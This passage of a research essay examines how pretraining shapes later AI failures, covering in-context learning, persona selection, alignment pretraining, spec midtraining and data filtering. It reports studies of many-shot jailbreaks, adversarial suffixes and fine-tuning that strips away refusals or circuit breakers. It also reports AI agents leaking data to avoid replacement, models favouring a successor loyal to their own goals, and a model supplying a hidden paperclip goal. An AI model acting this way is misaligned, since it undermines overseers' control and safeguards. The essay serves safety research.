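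Zhao and Zhong also measured how the teacher's instruction shifted its activations just before it wrote the numbers. They added a fraction of this shift to the original model and recorded which traits became more probable. Across 12 sets of experiments with Qwen2.5, the correlation between these changes in trait probability and those caused by fine-tuning ranged from 0.35 to 0.81. The effect of an instruction on activations therefore partly predicts what another copy of the model learns from the resulting data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) similarly describes the transferred trait as a steering vector that the student learns from the teacher.

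The instruction in these experiments states the preference, whereas the student is trained only on numbers. The correlation is therefore between the state an instruction produces and the state training produces. It doesn't show that a model would reach the same state by reading the numbers.

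## What pretraining contributes to later failures

When a base model repeats the chewing-gum myth, the failure comes from its pretraining. Under the single-process argument, this is another case of the failure seen in jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning. But pretraining may also build the ability that many-shot jailbreaking exploits and supply the characters that harmful fine-tuning brings out. If so, failures at the two later stages depend on what the model learned in pretraining, and the three stages aren't parallel.

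### Where learning from prompts comes from

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) looks for the origin of in-context learning in the training data. The researchers trained small transformers on images of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each sequence contained eight labelled images, then a ninth for the model to label. A character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either find the character earlier in the sequence and copy its label, or memorise the labels of all the characters, called in-weights learning.

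The researchers used two tests to distinguish these strategies. The test for in-context learning used characters the model had never seen, randomly labeled 0 or 1, so that the model could infer the labels only from the sequence. The test for in-weights learning used familiar characters that hadn't appeared earlier in the sequence.

In-context learning emerged only if characters came in bursts, with several copies in one sequence, and the data included many characters that each appeared rarely. Ordinary text has both properties. A medical term may appear ten times in one article and almost nowhere else, so a model gains more from looking back through the article than from slowly memorising the term. In-context learning also became stronger when a character's label varied between sequences but not within them, much as a word with several meanings usually keeps one of them throughout a document.

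In most of these experiments, one ability grew at the expense of the other. The two abilities coexisted when the frequencies followed Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common item appears about a tenth as often as the most common. Many languages roughly follow this law. Recurrent networks never learned in context from this data, although they did in Xie and colleagues' artificial language. This may be because Xie and colleagues' prompts only required a model to recognise a familiar concept, while these tests required it to attach a new label to an unfamiliar character.

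The evidence from real text is less clear. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) links burstier training sequences to better in-context learning, but the benefit may come from less distracting text in each sequence. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that data with more weight on rare cases helps a model select the right task from a prompt, but hurts its performance on new tasks when training data is limited.

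A model can learn from examples in its prompt without having read any human writing, and so without having read about any human character. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), a model learned to do six tasks in context, including reversing strings and adding numbers, after pretraining on sequences from a generator that was itself improving. Pretraining on text therefore contributes to later failures in two separate ways. It gives the model a way of learning from examples, and it supplies the characters and knowledge that the examples can bring out.

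Prompting depends on pretraining more than fine-tuning does. Gradient descent can train a network that starts with random weights, but no prompt can teach such a network anything. Many-shot jailbreaking and harmful fine-tuning both rely on pretraining for the content of the harmful answers, but only the jailbreak also relies on pretraining for the model's ability to learn from the examples it is given.

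### Why the ability can fade

Chan and colleagues had stopped training after about 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, ran similar experiments for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then faded as in-weights learning took over, while the training loss kept falling. This was surprising because every training sequence contained the answer, so the model never needed to memorise anything.

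In-context learning declined more slowly with more characters, and the decline began later when the characters' frequencies followed Zipf's law. Making the model deeper had no consistent effect. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline. When Singh and colleagues replaced the images with word vectors from Llama models, in-context learning peaked and faded sooner, perhaps because that dataset was smaller.

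*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the decline by treating pretraining as Bayesian. One of its tasks is to predict the colours of balls drawn from an urn. Suppose the training data came from only two urns, one 20% red and one 80% red, and the model has seen six red balls and four blue ones. A model that has memorised the urns assigns the 80% urn 16 times the probability of the 20% urn, and gives red a probability of 0.76 on the next draw. A model that allows for any mixture of colours gives red a probability of 7/12, or 0.58.

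Memorising gives better predictions for the training urns and worse ones for new urns. It also requires a more complex strategy when there are many urns. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that training favours strategies that are simple and fit the data well, and that fit counts for more as training continues, so a model can begin with the general strategy and end up memorising. A formula with three fitted numbers predicted their transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, in three kinds of task.

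Other explanations are possible. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that the general strategy is just a rough version of the memorised one, so a model that generalises hasn't finished fitting its data. In *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that activations which separated individual images well tended to separate contexts badly. A redesigned model, with one pathway for individual images and another for contexts, kept both abilities.

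Wurgaft and colleagues use Bayes' rule to describe both training and prompting, but in their account the two update different things. Training changes how much weight the model gives to each strategy, while a prompt changes how probable each task is under a given strategy. An example may therefore have different effects in training and in a prompt, even though the same rule describes both.

None of this shows that language models are losing the ability to learn from prompts. Shen and colleagues found that this ability stayed fairly steady through the part of GPT-J's pretraining that they followed, and large models clearly both remember facts and learn from examples. So we have no reason yet to expect longer pretraining to stop many-shot jailbreaking from working.

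### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic (2026), gives the most developed account of pretraining as a source of characters. The three researchers regard neither of its two main claims as original. The first is that a model learns during pretraining to simulate a huge range of characters, because predicting what people write requires modeling their beliefs and aims. The second is that later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished model behaves.

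The account predicts that training on an example will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request. Someone who slips security flaws into a beginner's code is probably malicious, which would explain emergent misalignment. If the user asked for flawed code, the person writing it is only being obliging, which would explain inoculation.

Training a model on descriptions of a behavior can have the same effect as training it on demonstrations. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training data contained no examples of this.

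The account also draws on odd behaviour that probably nobody trained into a model. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model supplied the goal of making paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. Inside misaligned versions of GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature that is also active on pretraining text quoting morally questionable characters. Because prompts and fine-tuning both move activations along persona vectors, Marks and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning, like prompting, can be regarded as conditioning, a view close to the hidden-variable claim.

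Adversarial suffixes, a well-known kind of jailbreak, may not work by changing the model's estimate of which persona applies. Marks and colleagues doubt that a model considers the Assistant more likely to comply with a request because it contains a string of nonsense. They suggest, plausibly, that the suffixes exploit a bug in the simulation, which they compare to changing a character in a story by getting the author drunk.

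Refusals may not come entirely from pretraining either. Most features that researchers find in finished models also exist in the base models, but a small share are new (less than 1% in one study), and these often concern refusal. So the safeguard that jailbreaks bypass may be partly an addition to the persona that pretraining supplied. Marks and colleagues also warn that features from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias the evidence in favour of their account.

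They say they are unsure how much behaviour personas explain. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, something with its own goals is only playing the Assistant. A strict version of the conditioning view, in which fine-tuning only updates the model's beliefs about its text, seems too strong to them.

In one experiment by Marks and colleagues, a user's message tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it will get a probability problem if a coin lands heads and a very harmful task if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the result. Asked to continue it, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of this test, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Because the trained model was completing the user's message, the Assistant's preferences had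 affected text outside the Assistant's own turns. Marks and colleagues think several of the competing views could explain this.

Longer reinforcement learning might weaken the account. Training can certainly produce goal pursuit without a persona from pretraining, as it does in networks that learn chess or Go from scratch. Whether it does so in language models depends partly on how much they learn after pretraining, and the evidence cited on this is mixed. Guo and colleagues found that models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but Donoway and colleagues found that small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Developers expanded this later training substantially in 2025, and Marks and colleagues had no sense that their account was predicting behaviour less well. However, they did not measure this, and they consider it possible that the account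 will become much less useful.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

If pretraining supplies the characters, then changing the pretraining text should change how the finished assistant behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four models, each with 6.9 billion weights. The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most text about AI, along with unflattering stories about robots and other intelligent machines. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a dilemma. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

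All four models then went through the same fine-tuning, first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The test presented dilemmas with two possible actions. In one dilemma, the model had to choose whether to make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own goals. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action when they were told in the prompt that they were an AI.

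| Pretraining text | Base model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9.2% | 12.4% |

The good documents had a large effect that survived fine-tuning. It also extended to dilemmas none of the invented documents covered, where the base model's rate fell from 40% to 6%. The bad documents had a small effect that didn't extend to these dilemmas and reversed after fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues think a model pretrained on more examples of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

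In this study, training on documents about bad AI led to a worse assistant only when the documents came late in pretraining. Models trained on them only in the last 10% or last 1% of pretraining still chose the misaligned action about 47% of the time after fine-tuning. Marks and colleagues cite the study as evidence for the broader claim that training on such documents leads to a worse assistant.

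These results count against the idea that fine-tuning adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of misbehaviour. If it did, it would have moved all four models in the same direction. Instead, the log-odds fell by 0.15 for the model trained on ordinary text and by 1.04 for the one that read about bad AI, but rose by 0.33 for the one that read about good AI. The wording of the test changed somewhat between the two stages, which could account for some of the difference, and each figure comes from a single training run.

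The benefit of the good documents survived further fine-tuning on harmless Python code and multiple-choice questions, but it gave little protection against emergent misalignment. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four became misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. The study doesn't settle whether a low starting rate of misbehaviour would protect against adversarial prompts, because its dilemmas tempt a model to misbehave but aren't designed to defeat its safeguards.

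### The same fine-tuning with different results

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model is trained on invented documents about its specification, the developer's description of how it should behave and why. They used two copies of a Llama base model. The first copy's documents explained certain cheese preferences by the value of affordable goods, and the second's explained the same preferences by a fondness for American things. Both copies then received identical fine-tuning on statements such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

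Bayes' rule can explain this simply. Suppose the documents make affordability ten times as probable as patriotism as the reason for the assistant's tastes. If both reasons predict the cheese preferences equally well, the cheese examples can't change that ratio, however many there are. They can only rule out other explanations, such as that the assistant has no wider values. Gradient descent can also explain the result, since it started from different weights in the two models. Under either explanation, the examples alone don't determine what a model will learn from them.

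The researchers then tried the method on a more serious problem. Models played a company's email agent that discovers it may be replaced and could prevent this by doing harm, for instance by leaking data. The table gives the average rate of harmful behaviour. The fine-tuning used ordinary conversations, and the version in the middle column also included written reasoning.

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning alone | Documents, then fine-tuning |
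|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to this result. When fine-tuning didn't include written reasoning, models trained on the documents needed 40 to 60 times less fine-tuning data to reach the same level as models that weren't. But with enough fine-tuning data and written reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents.

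The effect survives the fine-tuning that follows, since it appears only in combination with that fine-tuning. The researchers' post on the method does not report any attempt to undo the effect with further training or any test with jailbreaks. Unlike the threat of replacement, which puts pressure on a model, a jailbreak is written to get past the model's safeguards.

### Knowledge that is missing and knowledge that is suppressed

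A restaurant's AI assistant may not reveal a sauce recipe either because it learned the recipe and was then trained to withhold it, or because the recipe was never in its training data. Jailbreaks and fine-tuning on other recipes can't extract the recipe from an assistant that never learned it. Safety training mostly produces models that withhold what they have learned, while filtering the pretraining data aims to prevent them from learning it at all.

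In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering pretraining data to remove biology that could help people do harm. Their stricter filter removed 8.4% of the documents from the main part of pretraining, and they trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. These models did no better than chance on questions about the removed biology when the prompt didn't list the answer choices, but their other abilities didn't suffer.

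The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about that subject. Safeguards added after pretraining typically fail within several hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble the activations that harmful text produces. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, because training on unrelated text can uncover knowledge that a model has suppressed. The same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models, which lacked the knowledge and couldn't gain it from unrelated text.

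Filtering also helped against some adversarial prompts. The filtered models revealed less than an unfiltered model when the prompt contained 16 example questions with answers, or a string optimised to draw out the knowledge. But when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it as well as any other model would. Circuit breaking hindered this, so the two methods complement each other, although no combination withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage.

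The passages came from the same documents the researchers had used for fine-tuning. A single passage in the prompt therefore immediately gave the model the sort of knowledge that long training on all the documents largely failed to give it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that reading a text has the effect of training on it. The comparison isn't exact, because the main fine-tuning tests used different questions, and finding an answer in a passage is easier than recalling one.

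Filtering works less well on tendencies than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also examined models that Maini and colleagues had pretrained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. These models weren't consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and prompts with harmful examples still worked on them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as complying with requests doesn't depend on such knowledge. A model could pick up that tendency from almost any text in which one person helps another.

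This would explain why Qi and colleagues needed only ten examples to undo a model's refusals, since the model could already comply and write the answer. Orgad and colleagues' pruned models were an intermediate case, because fine-tuning restored their compliance more fully than the content of their answers.

### Reverting to pretraining

Suppressed behaviour might also return without anyone trying to bring it back. Tice and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Ji and colleagues that language models resist further training and tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining. Ji and colleagues call this elasticity, and their results suggest that it increases with model size and the amount of data.

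A prompt can have a similar effect without changing the weights. Marks and colleagues prompted Claude Opus 4.6 with "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation formatting. The model continued the text as if it were part of a computer file, much as a base model might. Other researchers have found that asking an assistant to repeat one word many times can eventually make it produce text like its pretraining data. Fine-tuning seems to have tied the Assistant to a particular format and left much of the base model's behaviour unchanged outside it.

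Tice and colleagues' models allow a clear test of elasticity. The model that had read about badly behaved AI chose the misaligned action 51% of the time before fine-tuning and 27% afterwards. If further training had undone the fine-tuning, the rate should have risen back towards 51%, but it stayed at about 27% while the model trained on another 728 million tokens of code and multiple-choice questions. The result covers one kind of training data and fairly small models, so elasticity might still appear with other data or larger models.

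Emergent misalignment in the same models wasn't simply a return to the base model's behaviour. The model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action only 9% of the time before any fine-tuning, but much more often after training on narrow bad advice. The model pretrained on very little text about AI also became misaligned. If bad advice brings out a character from pretraining, that character doesn't have to come from text about AI, since web text is full of people who give bad advice.
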